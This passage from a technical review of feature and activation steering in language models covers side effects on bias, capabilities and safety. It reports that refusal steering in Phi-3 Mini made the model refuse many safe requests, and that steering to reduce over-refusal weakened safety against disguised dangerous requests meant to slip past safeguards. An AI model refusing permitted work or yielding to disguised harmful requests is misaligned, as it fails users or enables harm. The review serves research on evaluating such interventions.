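Steering 50% of tokens instead of 90% loses only a tenth of the reduction in toxicity but more than half of the increase in fear. Eshraghi and colleagues conclude that steering every token is largely unnecessary. That conclusion fits the toxicity result much better than the fear result. Increasing fear is closer to the usual aim of amplifying a feature, which is to introduce something the model wasn't going to write.

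Steering fewer tokens made the text more fluent. In Gemma, on the toxicity task, both perplexity and the share of repeated word sequences rose steadily with the share of tokens steered. This makes sense if constantly pushing the model towards the same words starts the repetition, because unsteered tokens could let it return to normal text.

But steering half of the tokens also means less steering overall, so lowering the coefficient at every token might have had the same benefit. When Eshraghi and colleagues steered every token, the effect levelled off as the coefficient rose, and they had set the coefficient just below the point where the text broke down. A somewhat lower coefficient might therefore have preserved most of the effect too. They also found that the best coefficient rises as the share of steered tokens falls, so raising one can partly make up for lowering the other. To show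 that skipping tokens has an advantage of its own, they would need to compare the fluency of both approaches at the same steering effect.

Eshraghi and colleagues also used three safeguards in every steering experiment: a repetition penalty, a limit on how far the activation can move along the steering vector, and a step that shrinks the steered activation back to its original length. Shrinking the activation doesn't change what the next layer computes, since that layer rescales its input anyway, but it prevents a longer activation from reducing the relative effect of later layers' updates. In a test on Gemma, the three safeguards together reduced perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition by roughly two thirds. They weren't tested separately, so the repetition penalty may account for much of the improvement. The limit may also have weakened the steering, and the researchers don't report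 measurements of the steering effect with and without the safeguards.

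## Effects on behaviour other than the target

Steering can change a model's behaviour in unwanted ways well before the text breaks down. In *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) asked Claude 3 Sonnet to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" while they amplified a feature labelled "gender bias awareness". Without steering, the model offered six completions, calling the nurse "he" in some and "she" in others. At a steering coefficient of 5, it gave one completion, with "she", and explained that most nurses have historically been women. At 12, it greeted the user and talked about women in elementary teaching, without completing the sentence or mentioning nurses.

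All of this text is readable, so a fluency score would hardly change. A false or irrelevant sentence can have as low a perplexity as a correct one, and a judge who rates only fluency can score it just as highly. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the wrong letter is as fluent as the right one. The answer about teachers would lose marks on AxBench's relevance rating, but the one about the nursing profession probably would not. Researchers have to test the other behaviours directly to find side effects like these.

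### Features linked to social bias

The nurse example comes from Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), published five months after Golden Gate Claude. The team chose 29 features from the same SAE, most of them active on text about gender, age, race, disability, politics or neutrality, and steered with each at nine coefficients between −20 and 20.

At each coefficient, the team tested the model's knowledge with MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. They also tested it on BBQ, which covers nine kinds of social bias, and on opinion questions about abortion and immigration. Running every test on every feature let them see effects they had not been looking for.

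Steering with coefficients between −5 and 5 had little effect on accuracy in the knowledge tests, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. The team was surprised that the range was about the same for all 29 features, possibly because the damage depended mainly on the size of the push rather than its direction. But they tested only nine coefficients, so they could easily have missed smaller differences between features.

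Within the safe range, steering still had unexpected effects. Raising the coefficient of the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, although text about age bias doesn't necessarily activate the feature. Someone reading the label might also have expected gender bias to fall. Anthropic points out that such labels describe the topic of the texts that activate a feature, not whether amplifying it will increase or reduce bias.

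On the opinion questions, a feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points over the same range. It also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs changed that share by only 3.9 points.

This effect may be due more to the model than to the feature. Durmus and colleagues also prompted the unsteered model to take a view on abortion, then asked it about immigration. It chose anti-immigration answers 16% of the time when told to be generally in favour of abortion rights and 51% when told to be generally against abortion. The model therefore seems to associate the two opinions even without steering, and a method that changed one without the other would have to overcome that association. Prompting wasn't very predictable either, since telling the model to support abortion rights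 strongly, instead of generally, raised the share of anti-immigration answers from 16% to 41%.

A broad effect can also be useful. Amplifying a feature for neutrality and impartiality lowered the scores for all nine kinds of bias in BBQ, but also slightly lowered accuracy on the test. A feature for multiple perspectives also tended to lower the bias scores, without reducing accuracy. Raising its coefficient from 0 to 5 reduced age bias by 17%, disability bias by 7% and the overall score by about 3%. Some BBQ questions can't be answered from the text provided, so a model steered towards neutrality may more often answer that it can't tell. That would lower the bias scores and also explain some lost accuracy on questions that do have an answer.

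The individual numbers are rough because the team estimated each probability from ten sampled answers per question. With 319 combinations of 29 features and 11 kinds of bias, some of the most striking shifts may be partly due to chance. The team didn't compare the features with random directions. They also steered the model while it processed the question, which could have changed how it interpreted the question as well as how it answered.

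### A refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tested whether steering could make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model now several generations old, safer without retraining it. They recorded which SAE features were active while the model refused one dangerous request, then clamped each of the 52 features to 12 on a sample of other requests. For the main experiments, they kept the feature that most increased refusals of unsafe requests.

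The table shows how this feature affected refusals and two tests of ability. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, which the model solves in writing. In the last row, the experimenters steered the model only if a classifier had labelled the request unsafe.

| Phi-3 Mini | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
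| Safety prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Refusal feature at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Refusal feature at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| Another refusal feature at 12 | 79.1% | 19.5% | 57.5% | 76.9% |
| Refusal feature at 12, unsafe requests only | 85.9% | 9.1% | 66.2% | 84.7% |

A model that refuses more unsafe requests might be expected to refuse more safe ones too. The loss of ability is more surprising, because O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's answers to the benchmark questions. The model got more answers wrong in every category of MMLU, including mathematics. It also strongly preferred answer C on MMLU, but that can't explain the drop on GSM8K, which isn't multiple choice. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, without steering, left MMLU at 66.5% and GSM8K at 85.7%, so the SAE itself didn't cause the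 drop.

The researchers also steered with a feature for Western philosophy, found in the same way, to test whether the loss of accuracy was specific to refusal. Accuracy fell even further in some cases. The model answered a question about cancelling a mobile subscription with a discussion of Kant, and said that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. These answers are mostly grammatical, so they would do well on a fluency test.

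Amplifying the philosophy feature did similar damage to the model's capabilities, though philosophy has no obvious connection with safety. This is good evidence against the idea that a model has to become less capable to become safer. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the damage reflects a general limitation of feature steering.

The control can't show whether any sufficiently large change to the activations would have done the same damage, since that would require a comparison with changes of equal size in random directions. The two refusal features suggest that the direction matters a lot. At the same clamp value, one lowered the model's GSM8K score by 47 percentage points and the other by only 6, though the feature that caused the larger drop also had the larger effect on refusals.

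The philosophy feature was also somewhat related to refusal. It was active during the original refusal, and in the first trial, steering with it raised the refusal rate for safe requests from about 6% to 30% and lowered the rate for unsafe ones from 58% to 34%. The classifier may have counted some off-topic responses about philosophy as refusals.

Much of the damage came from the last small increase in steering strength. Raising the clamp value from 10 to 12 increased the refusal rate for unsafe requests by 5 points but lowered the GSM8K score by 34 points. Weaker steering could be effective with little damage. Clamping both refusal features to 4 cut the success rate of one kind of automated attack from 54% to 13%, while the MMLU score fell by only 3 points and the GSM8K score didn't fall.

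The team found the same trade-off in Llama 3.1 8B, where different abilities failed at different steering strengths. Raising the strength of one refusal feature from 2.5 to 3 lowered the MMLU score from 59% to 53% and the GSM8K score from 61% to 7%. GSM8K requires a written solution, where errors and repetition have many more chances to build up than in the one-letter answers of MMLU. A multiple-choice test can therefore make a steered model look much more capable than it would be in normal use.

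Multiplying the refusal feature's own activation, instead of fixing it at a constant value, can also harm performance on ordinary questions. In the experiments, multiplying by 100 left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged, but multiplying by 500 reduced it to 1.8%, far below the 25% that guessing would give. Multiplying has no effect when a feature is inactive, so this one must be weakly active even on exam questions.

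Steering only on unsafe requests avoided most of the losses in the table because the experimenters steered the model on almost none of the benchmark questions. It didn't reduce the side effects when the model was steered. This approach also depends on the classifier, and it wouldn't help someone who wants to add a concept to every answer.

### Related behaviour and changed conditions

Knowledge tests can miss changes in behaviour closely related to the target. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, therefore divide specificity, meaning that steering changes only what it is supposed to change, into three kinds:

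- General specificity: the model keeps its fluency and its unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity: it keeps related behaviour that ought to stay the same.
- Robust specificity: it keeps that related behaviour under changed conditions, such as when users try to trick it.

If $m$ is a score for any of these, $M$ the original model and $M'$ the steered one, the side effect is

$$\Delta = m(M') - m(M)$$

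so a negative value means that steering did harm. Of the 12 earlier papers they reviewed, five had checked only coherence, including AxBench, and three had checked performance on benchmarks. Only two had tested a related behaviour, and none had tested it under changed conditions.

In their case study, Goyal and Daumé steered models that refuse harmless requests because the requests sound dangerous. They wanted the models to answer more of these requests, and the related behaviour was refusing requests that really are dangerous. For the changed conditions, they used dangerous requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. They tested five steering methods, in versions designed to preserve refusals of dangerous requests, on four instruction-tuned models. The table gives the changes for difference-in-means vectors, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

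| Model | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | Safety on dangerous requests | Safety on disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.08 | −0.07 | −0.04 | −0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.10 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.32 | +0.01 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.18 | 0.00 | +0.04 | −0.16 |

Steering had its intended effect, and most models passed the checks that researchers usually run. But all four models became less safe when dangerous requests were disguised, and the other steering methods had the same problem. Goyal and Daumé suggest that this happens because the model represents disguised requests much like harmless ones, so steering it towards answering harmless requests also affects how it responds to disguised ones.

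They found no statistically significant loss of general ability, except with one method in Qwen. With 500 questions per test, however, they could easily have missed a loss of a few percentage points. They chose coefficients that balanced the target against safety, whereas the worst results in Phi-3 Mini came from a clamp value chosen to maximise refusals. This could explain why they found so much less damage to general abilities.

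Goyal and Daumé left out SAE features because earlier results with them had been poor, so nobody knows whether SAE features have the same weakness. In the Phi-3 Mini experiments, amplifying the refusal feature made the model harder to manipulate over several turns of conversation, but refusal was the target, so this doesn't answer the question. The corresponding test would be whether a related behaviour, such as answering harmless requests, survives when users phrase the requests unusually.

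Side effects may also depend on how a model was trained. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper by Raedler, Li and colleagues, compared steering against social stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. In the pretrained models, steering suppressed stereotyped outputs. In the fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype, but this difference was not visible in aggregate scores. Raedler and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning may concentrate a model's activations along fewer directions, so that unrelated behaviours overlap more. If they are right, tests on pretrained models will underestimate the side effects in chat models.

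Researchers now measure side effects more often than they did in 2024, when *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* warned that many papers ignored or underestimated the damage to a model's performance. The benchmark *SteeringControl* (2025), for example, scores the steered behaviour and others that might shift. Both the success of steering and the side effects vary by model in its results.

### Predicting side effects before steering

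Testing every feature against every behaviour would take far too long, since an SAE can have millions of features. Duan therefore tried to predict which features would have the fewest side effects, using only information available before steering. The experiments covered 300 features in each of GPT-2 small, Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

For each feature, Duan took short passages from Wikipedia, some that activated the feature strongly, some that barely activated it and some chosen at random. Duan added the feature's decoder direction at the last token of each passage, with a coefficient of 1, and recorded the changes in the logits and in the activations of SAE features at a later layer.

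The first measure is stability, or how similar the effect is from one passage to the next. If $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in the logits for passage $i$ and $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ is the average change over $n$ passages, then

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl|\cos(\Delta\ell_i,\, \overline{\Delta\ell})\bigr|$$

A feature that always changes the logits in the same direction scores 1. Unrelated changes score above 0 because each change is included in the average it is compared with. If the changes all have the same length and are at right angles to one another, the score is $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ passages, or 0.1 for 100. The score also counts opposite effects as consistent because it uses the absolute value. A second version, signed stability, omits the absolute value.

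Collateral spread measures how many other features the steering disturbs. Duan counted the later features whose activation changed by more than 0.05, out of a fixed panel $\mathcal{P}$ of frequently active ones, and divided the average count by the average length of the logit change:

$$K = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \#\{\,j \in \mathcal{P} : |\Delta u_{ij}| > 0.05\,\}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert \Delta\ell_i \rVert}$$

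Here $\Delta u_{ij}$ is the change in later feature $j$ on passage $i$. A steering feature that disturbs 12 others on average and changes the logits by a vector of average length 4 has a score of 3. Dividing by the length keeps a feature from scoring low just because it has little effect.

The formulas for collateral effects and stability don't refer to the concept, which makes them easy to compute but harder to interpret. Amplifying a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge should activate later features for San Francisco and suspension bridges, and these would count as collateral effects even though they are related to the bridge. Similarly, a feature may need to promote different words in different sentences to express the same idea, which would make it count as less stable.

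#### How well the predictions worked

The predictors came from the SAE's weights and from ordinary text. They included the lengths of the encoder and decoder directions, how tightly other decoder directions cluster around the feature's own, which features tend to be active together, and how strongly the decoder direction would affect the logits if no later layers came between them. Duan combined them in a linear regression and tested it on held-out features.

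Predictions made without information about how strongly a feature normally activates had a rank correlation with signed stability of 0.55 in GPT-2, 0.59 in Pythia, 0.40 in Gemma and 0.45 in Llama. Their correlations with the number of disturbed features, before dividing by the effect on the logits, were 0.56, 0.61, 0.38 and 0.63 in the same four models. How often a feature is active was a much weaker predictor.

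Duan then selected the features with the best and worst predicted scores and used them to steer the model on new passages. Asterisks mark pairs whose difference could easily be due to chance.

| Model | Stability, predicted best | Stability, predicted worst | Collateral, predicted best | Collateral, predicted worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68* | 0.71* |
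| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174* | 0.214* | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220* | 0.212* | 0.209 | 0.281 |

Both measures improved only in GPT-2, the oldest of the four models. In Llama, the features with the best predictions had about a quarter less collateral spread but were no more stable. In Gemma, collateral spread was about 4% lower, and a small difference in the overall effect on the logits may have contributed to this. Each group had only 25 to 32 features.

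The low stability in the two larger models matters more for steering than the differences between groups. A score of about 0.2 means that a feature's effect in one context had little in common with its effect in another. In Gemma, signed stability was only about 0.1, so the effects often pointed in opposite directions. This fits Hoang and colleagues' earlier finding that removing a feature from Gemma 2 2B rarely changed the logits in a consistent way.

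No single property predicted side effects in all four models. Crowding was the best predictor in GPT-2. The direct effect on the logits best predicted how many features were disturbed in Pythia and Llama, and the length of the encoder direction best predicted signed stability in Gemma. Duan concludes that the method carries over between models, but the predictors don't. Someone using a new model would first have to steer with a few hundred of its features to fit the regression.

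A larger SAE didn't clearly reduce side effects. Anthropic had suggested that having more features might make each one narrower, with fewer side effects. Duan repeated the Llama experiment with an SAE about four times as large, and the predictions remained fairly accurate. But the difference in collateral spread between the features with the best and worst predictions was no longer statistically significant. The spread was about the same as before, at 0.248 and 0.293 for the two groups, but the later SAE used to measure it was also larger, so the figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

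#### A very small push

These results are weak evidence of how steering affects long answers, because Duan steered at one token, measured only the next-token prediction, and used a coefficient too small to change most text. Duan measured the shift in next-token probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In Gemma, the divergence averaged about 0.001, which by a standard inequality means that steering moved at most 2% to 3% of the total probability between tokens. By comparison, the experimenters in the Eiffel Tower experiment added a feature at every token with a coefficient of about 8, in the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model.

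When the push is small, the first-order formula should be accurate, which probably makes the effects easier to predict. In a test on GPT-2, the features with the best predicted scores were equally stable at coefficients of 0.5, 1 and 2, as expected if a larger push mainly scales up the same effect. Their advantage in collateral spread was clear at 0.5 and 1 but no longer statistically significant at 2. The predictions may therefore be least reliable at the strengths people use for steering.

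### Are easily steered features less clean?

In the minimum-coefficient study by Khan and colleagues, features with many close neighbours tended to need smaller coefficients. Overlap with those neighbours seems to be the reason, and it could also cause more side effects. If so, choosing features that need small coefficients would also mean choosing the ones that disturb the model most.

Duan's results give this idea some support. Crowding had a correlation of 0.47 with the number of later features disturbed in GPT-2, and −0.36 with stability in Pythia. But crowding did not help predict the number of disturbed features in Pythia. Other properties were better predictors in Gemma and Llama, the model families where Khan and colleagues found that crowded features were cheaper. No experiment has yet shown both effects for the same features.

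Duan also used the same coefficient for every feature, which puts crowded features at a disadvantage. Suppose that, at a coefficient of 1, steering with a crowded feature causes 15 units of unwanted change and steering with an isolated feature causes 10. If the crowded feature needs a coefficient of 3 and the isolated one needs 5, and unwanted change grows in proportion to the coefficient, the totals are 45 and 50. The crowded feature would then cause less unwanted change, even though it causes more at a coefficient of 1.

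The effect of steering also depends on what the neighbours represent. Neighbours that also promote refusal help a refusal feature produce refusals, but they could still make a model refuse harmless requests, as Phi-3 Mini did. Khan and colleagues propose measuring each feature's side effects at a coefficient of 1 and again at the smallest coefficient that works for that feature. The second measurement would show whether crowded features still have more side effects when each feature is steered no harder than necessary.

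## Directions and dictionaries built for their effect

Someone who picks a ready-made feature is limited to the direction the SAE learned. They can instead build a direction, or train a whole dictionary, for its effect on the model's output. This usually gives stronger steering, but it requires labelled data or extra measurements, and the result may no longer represent one concept.

### One vector that learns to detect and to steer

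ReFT-r1, the best-steering direction that Wu and colleagues tested in AxBench, is a single vector $w$ of length one for each concept. For each training text, the method does the following:

1. It computes a detection score for every token, $a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_i \cdot w)$, where $h_i$ is the residual stream at token $i$.
2. It averages the $k$ highest scores to get $\bar{a}$.
3. It adds $\bar{a}\,w$ to the residual stream at every token and runs the remaining layers.
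4. It adjusts $w$ to make the response in the text more probable, with a penalty on the scores outside the top $k$.

The objective is

$$\min_w \; -\sum_t \log P\bigl(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x;\; h_i + \bar{a}\,w\bigr) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i \,\notin\, \text{top } k} a_i$$

where $x$ is the instruction, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty.

Nothing in this formula rewards $w$ for labelling a text correctly. It can learn to detect anyway, because the size of the push depends on its own detection scores. Let $g$ be the gradient of the response's log-probability with respect to the added vector, which is the direction in which a small push would help the response most. Let $\bar{h}$ be the average activation at the $k$ highest-scoring tokens. Leaving out the penalty and the fixed length, the product rule gives

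$$\nabla_w \log P = \bar{a}\, g + (g \cdot w)\, \bar{h}$$

The first term turns $w$ towards directions that the later layers convert into the words of the response, since $g$ includes the Jacobian of those layers. The second term trains detection. If the response contains the concept, pushing along $w$ should make the response more probable, so $g \cdot w$ is positive and $w$ moves towards the activations in that text. In an ordinary answer, the push makes the response less probable, so $g \cdot w$ is negative and $w$ moves away from the activations. Training a linear probe involves no equivalent of the first term, so it can produce a direction that the later layers don't use.

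Generating the 144 labelled examples for a concept costs about $0.008, so generating them for 16,000 concepts would cost roughly $130. Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 on about that many concepts, and in a smaller test on ten concepts, scores levelled off with fewer than 144 examples. The main drawback is that someone has to name each concept first, whereas an SAE can find concepts nobody thought to look for.

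### A vector trained only for its effect

Wu and colleagues also tested a supervised steering vector, which leaves out the detection scores. Training adds $w$ to every token and adjusts $w$ to make responses with the concept more probable. Although the vector was trained only for its effect, it averaged 0.026, the lowest steering score in AxBench. It was still a good detector, with an AUROC of 0.912.

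I think the size of the push is a more likely explanation than the idea that a vector must be trained to detect a concept before it can steer towards it.

Training always used a coefficient of 1, while the test scaled the coefficient to the vector's highest activation, so training may not have made the vector effective at the strengths used in the test. ReFT-r1 avoids this mismatch because its detection scores set the steering strength in training as well as in the test.

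The vector's length may have further weakened its steering. Wu and colleagues report that a supervised vector is hard to steer with when they fix its length at one, which is small compared with the length of a typical activation. But they also write that they exempted this method from the constraint, so it isn't clear whether the vector that scored 0.026 had its length fixed.

Later work supports the explanation based on coefficients. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) agree that training with a fixed coefficient of 1 doesn't produce effective vectors, so they train the coefficient together with the direction. For a residual stream with $n$ entries, they set the coefficient's starting value and learning rate in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, and those of the direction's entries in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so that both keep learning and neither dominates.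 This removes the need to search for a coefficient for each concept, which took 140 answers per concept in AxBench. Their best version steers only a few tokens of the prompt, and it outperformed vectors applied to every token on AxBench.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, instead draw the coefficient at random during training. They also replace the objective with one that compares two responses to the same instruction, $y^c$ with the concept and $y$ without it. When the experimenters add the vector, training increases

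$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta}{|y^c|}\log p(y^c \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p(y \mid x)$$

where $|y|$ is the length of a response and $\beta$ gives more weight to $y^c$ if the unsteered model finds it improbable. A second term does the reverse: it removes the vector's direction from the activations and rewards the response without the concept. On Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, this method steered better than methods trained only to predict the response, though not as well as prompting. It needs 72 pairs of responses per concept.

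Neither method trains its vector to detect anything, so detection is probably not what makes ReFT-r1 steer well, even if one vector can both detect and steer.

### Aiming at a feature's effect

SAE-Targeted Steering needs no labelled texts. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) measured what thousands of vectors do to a model's text, then used the measurements to work out a vector for the effect they wanted. They found another feature that promotes something other than what it detects. In Gemma 2 2B, amplifying a feature that detects months following a day, as in "1st of January", made the model write the digits of years.

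They began with 50,000 candidate vectors, all decoder directions from a large SAE at layer 12. They scaled each one so that it raised the model's prediction loss by 0.5, and let the steered model write. Then they fed the text back through the model up to layer 12 and recorded how active each of the 16,384 features in a smaller SAE was, compared with unsteered text:

$$y = \mathbb{E}_{\text{steered}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unsteered}}[f(x)]$$

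This shows which features the finished text activates, not how the push spreads to features in later layers.

Next, they fitted a linear map that predicts the effects $y$ from a steering vector $v$:

$$\hat{y} = vM + b$$

Each feature $j$ has its own column $M_j$, and $b$ is the part of the effect that doesn't depend on the direction. To steer towards feature $j$, they used

$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j \rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb \rVert}$$

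and rescaled the result to length one. The first part is the direction with the largest predicted effect on feature $j$, and the second part counteracts the general effects of steering.

The formula doesn't explicitly limit changes to other features, but Chalnev and colleagues think the scaling of the candidates does so indirectly. Suppose two vectors raise the wedding feature equally per unit of length, but the first also disturbs many other features. If the first reaches the loss limit at a coefficient of 20 and the second at 60, the second will show three times the effect on the wedding feature. Because the fit treats both vectors as having length one, $M_j$ will point more towards the second.

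Solving the map directly for a vector that raises one feature and leaves the rest unchanged worked much worse, with an average score of 0.120. A vector with about 2,300 entries can't control 16,384 features independently, so small errors in the map may have a large effect on the solution.

#### Comparison with plain features

Chalnev and colleagues tested nine targets, including London, weddings and anger, on continuations of "I think". GPT-4o-mini rated how well each text met the target and how coherent it was. The researchers rescaled both ratings to between 0 and 1 and multiplied them. At the best coefficient for each target, SAE-Targeted Steering averaged 0.360, compared with 0.129 for the plain feature and 0.217 for the difference in means. For London, SAE-Targeted Steering scored 0.538 and the plain feature scored 0.006.

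The second part of the formula may have slightly inflated the method's results. Used alone, it raised the coherence rating from about 0.64 to 0.72, perhaps because it adds proper nouns that the judge associates with coherent text. But this increase is far too small to explain a nearly threefold difference.

A much simpler correction also achieved most of the improvement. Chalnev and colleagues computed a single rotation from decoder directions to effective steering directions, applied it to each feature, and then subtracted the same general part. The average score was 0.312. Decoder directions may therefore differ from the effective directions in a partly systematic way, although for the Christian target the rotated feature scored only 0.087, slightly below the plain one.

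Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, reused the map to target several features at once. To choose them, they compared feature activations on texts with and without the desired behaviour, discarded features active on more than 1% of tokens or mainly on the start-of-text marker, and kept those whose activations differed most. They repeated the nine tests with all four methods.

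| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE feature | 0.140 | 0.227 |
| Difference in means | 0.220 | 0.273 |
| SAE-Targeted Steering | 0.365 | 0.347 |
| Several targeted features | 0.470 | 0.398 |

Soo and colleagues' method has a smaller advantage over simpler methods in the larger model, where the difference in means did best on some targets. They also searched for the best number of features to target, which may explain some of their method's advantage.

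Targeting features didn't prevent damage to other abilities. In the 2B model, MMLU accuracy barely changed under all four methods at coefficients below 50, but it fell sharply between 50 and 150.

The main drawback is the amount of text that measurement requires. If each of the 50,000 candidates needed the 896 continuations of 32 tokens that Chalnev and colleagues used to study individual features, the model had to generate about 1.4 billion tokens. Every layer also needs its own map, and Soo and colleagues worked only at layer 12 because no other layer's map was public. The method also can't steer toward a concept for which the SAE has no feature. The SAE for the 9B model had no feature specific to London, so Chalnev and colleagues combined features for large cities, cities and the United Kingdom.

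### Adding a feature's neighbours

An SAE may split one concept across several features, so another option is to combine those features. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* used an early version of this approach in 2025, removing irrelevant features from a difference-in-means vector and adding related ones.

In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) build on methods that make a steering vector from the $k$ features with the best statistical scores, such as the largest difference in average activation between two sets of texts. Their method, NIFS, selects only some of the $k$ features this way. For the rest, it uses the selected features' nearest neighbours among the top $2k$, based on the cosine similarity of their directions. It multiplies each neighbour's weight by its similarity to the closest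 selected feature, so that more distant neighbours have less effect on the vector.

The tests covered three tasks: following the prompt when it contradicts what the model learned in training, making text more positive, and making it less toxic. Across these tasks, four selection methods and three models, NIFS improved the success rate in 35 of 36 comparisons, but the average gain was only about 1.3 percentage points. For the two smaller models, which had five runs each, 17 of 24 gains were statistically significant at a lenient 10% threshold.

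The largest gain, from 80.8% to 85.3%, was for reducing toxicity in Llama 2 7B. That result deserves some caution because gibberish also counts as non-toxic. The same selection method made this model's text collapse when it used more features, so the researchers limited it to 100.

Similarity seems to matter. On the toxicity task in Gemma 2 2B, the original selection methods averaged 68.6% and NIFS averaged 69.9%. Replacing the neighbours with random features from the same pool lowered the average to 66.4%, and using ten times as many features gave almost the same result.

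But similar directions don't always have similar meanings. In the published examples, a feature for strong anger has neighbours for profanity and negative emotion, at similarities of only about 0.2. A feature for differing perspectives in relationships has neighbours for women's health at work and for programming errors, at similarities of 0.54 and 0.44. Unless the labels are wrong, the weighting here favours the less relevant neighbours. Chalnev and colleagues had found that grouping features by their effects worked better than grouping them by direction. The features similar in direction to a wedding feature included ones for parents and siblings, while those with similar effects included ones for the bride and groom, the ceremony and the venue.

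NIFS needs contrasting texts and a search for the best number of neighbours. One feature also no longer stands for one concept, since the final vector can be a weighted sum of a hundred or more features.

### Changing how the dictionary is trained

The methods above leave the SAE as it is. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, changed its training by adding a penalty on large weights:

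$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda_w\bigl(\lVert W_{\mathrm{enc}} \rVert^2 + \lVert W_{\mathrm{dec}} \rVert^2\bigr)$$

$W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ contain all the encoder and decoder directions. The SAEs were TopK SAEs, which need no sparsity penalty. Training fixed the length of every decoder direction at one, so in practice the new penalty affected only the encoder.

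The penalty doesn't include the model's output, but it could still help because it discourages large noise-cancelling weights in an encoder direction, much as $\lambda$ did in Sadeghi and Becker's family of directions between a filter and a difference in means. The encoder direction may then be closer to the decoder direction, so that what a feature detects is closer to what it adds.

Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia 70M, a very small model. Across three runs that differed only in their random starting point, less than 2% of the features in ordinary SAEs recurred, compared with about 35% of the surviving features in SAEs trained with the penalty.

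For the steering test, they sampled 300 features from each kind of SAE and amplified each with a coefficient of 5 on three prompts. A judge model rated whether the steered text was more closely related to the feature's label than the unsteered text. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. The correlation between a feature's interpretability score and its steering success also rose, from 0.060 to 0.144, but remained weak.

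These rates leave out features without a valid label. All 300 features from the ordinary SAE had one, but only 185 of the 300 from the regularised SAE did. If the other 115 counted as failures, the regularised SAE's success rate would be 8.0%, and the difference between the two SAEs could easily be due to chance.

The penalty also eliminated about 90% of the features, leaving 1,699 of 16,384. If the measured rates hold for all the remaining labelled features, roughly 140 of them steer, compared with about 1,000 in the ordinary SAE, although many of those 1,000 may be redundant. Jedryszek and Crook suspect, but didn't test, that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn similar ones.

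Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, include the effect in the training objective itself. They train a separate dictionary for each layer, starting from the end of the network. The last one learns to preserve the model's next-token probabilities. Each earlier one learns to predict the features that will be active in the next layer:

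$$\mathcal{L}^{(t)} = \lVert \hat{z}^{(t+1)} - z^{(t+1)} \rVert^2$$

Here $z^{(t+1)}$ contains the feature activations at the next layer and $\hat{z}^{(t+1)}$ the prediction.

They steered eight small models towards positive or negative sentiment and towards truthful answers, and compared methods at an equal change in the models' output probabilities. Their method did best in 15 of 16 cases. In GPT-2 Small, it shifted the probability of positive sentiment by 0.167, compared with 0.124 for ordinary SAEs and 0.155 for SAEs trained only to preserve the output. Training took about 1.5 times as long as for an ordinary SAE. However, each steering vector combined many features and acted at every layer, so the results don't show whether a single feature steers better.

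### Is a built direction still a feature?

If an SAE feature steers the text towards the concept it detects, that is evidence about how the model represents the concept. A vector trained to produce the concept is weaker evidence, because training might find a direction that works even if the model never uses it on its own.

Jørgensen and Hansen think of an SAE as a set of linear probes whose labels are unknown. On this view, the difference is smaller, because a ReFT-r1 vector is much the same kind of object with a known label.

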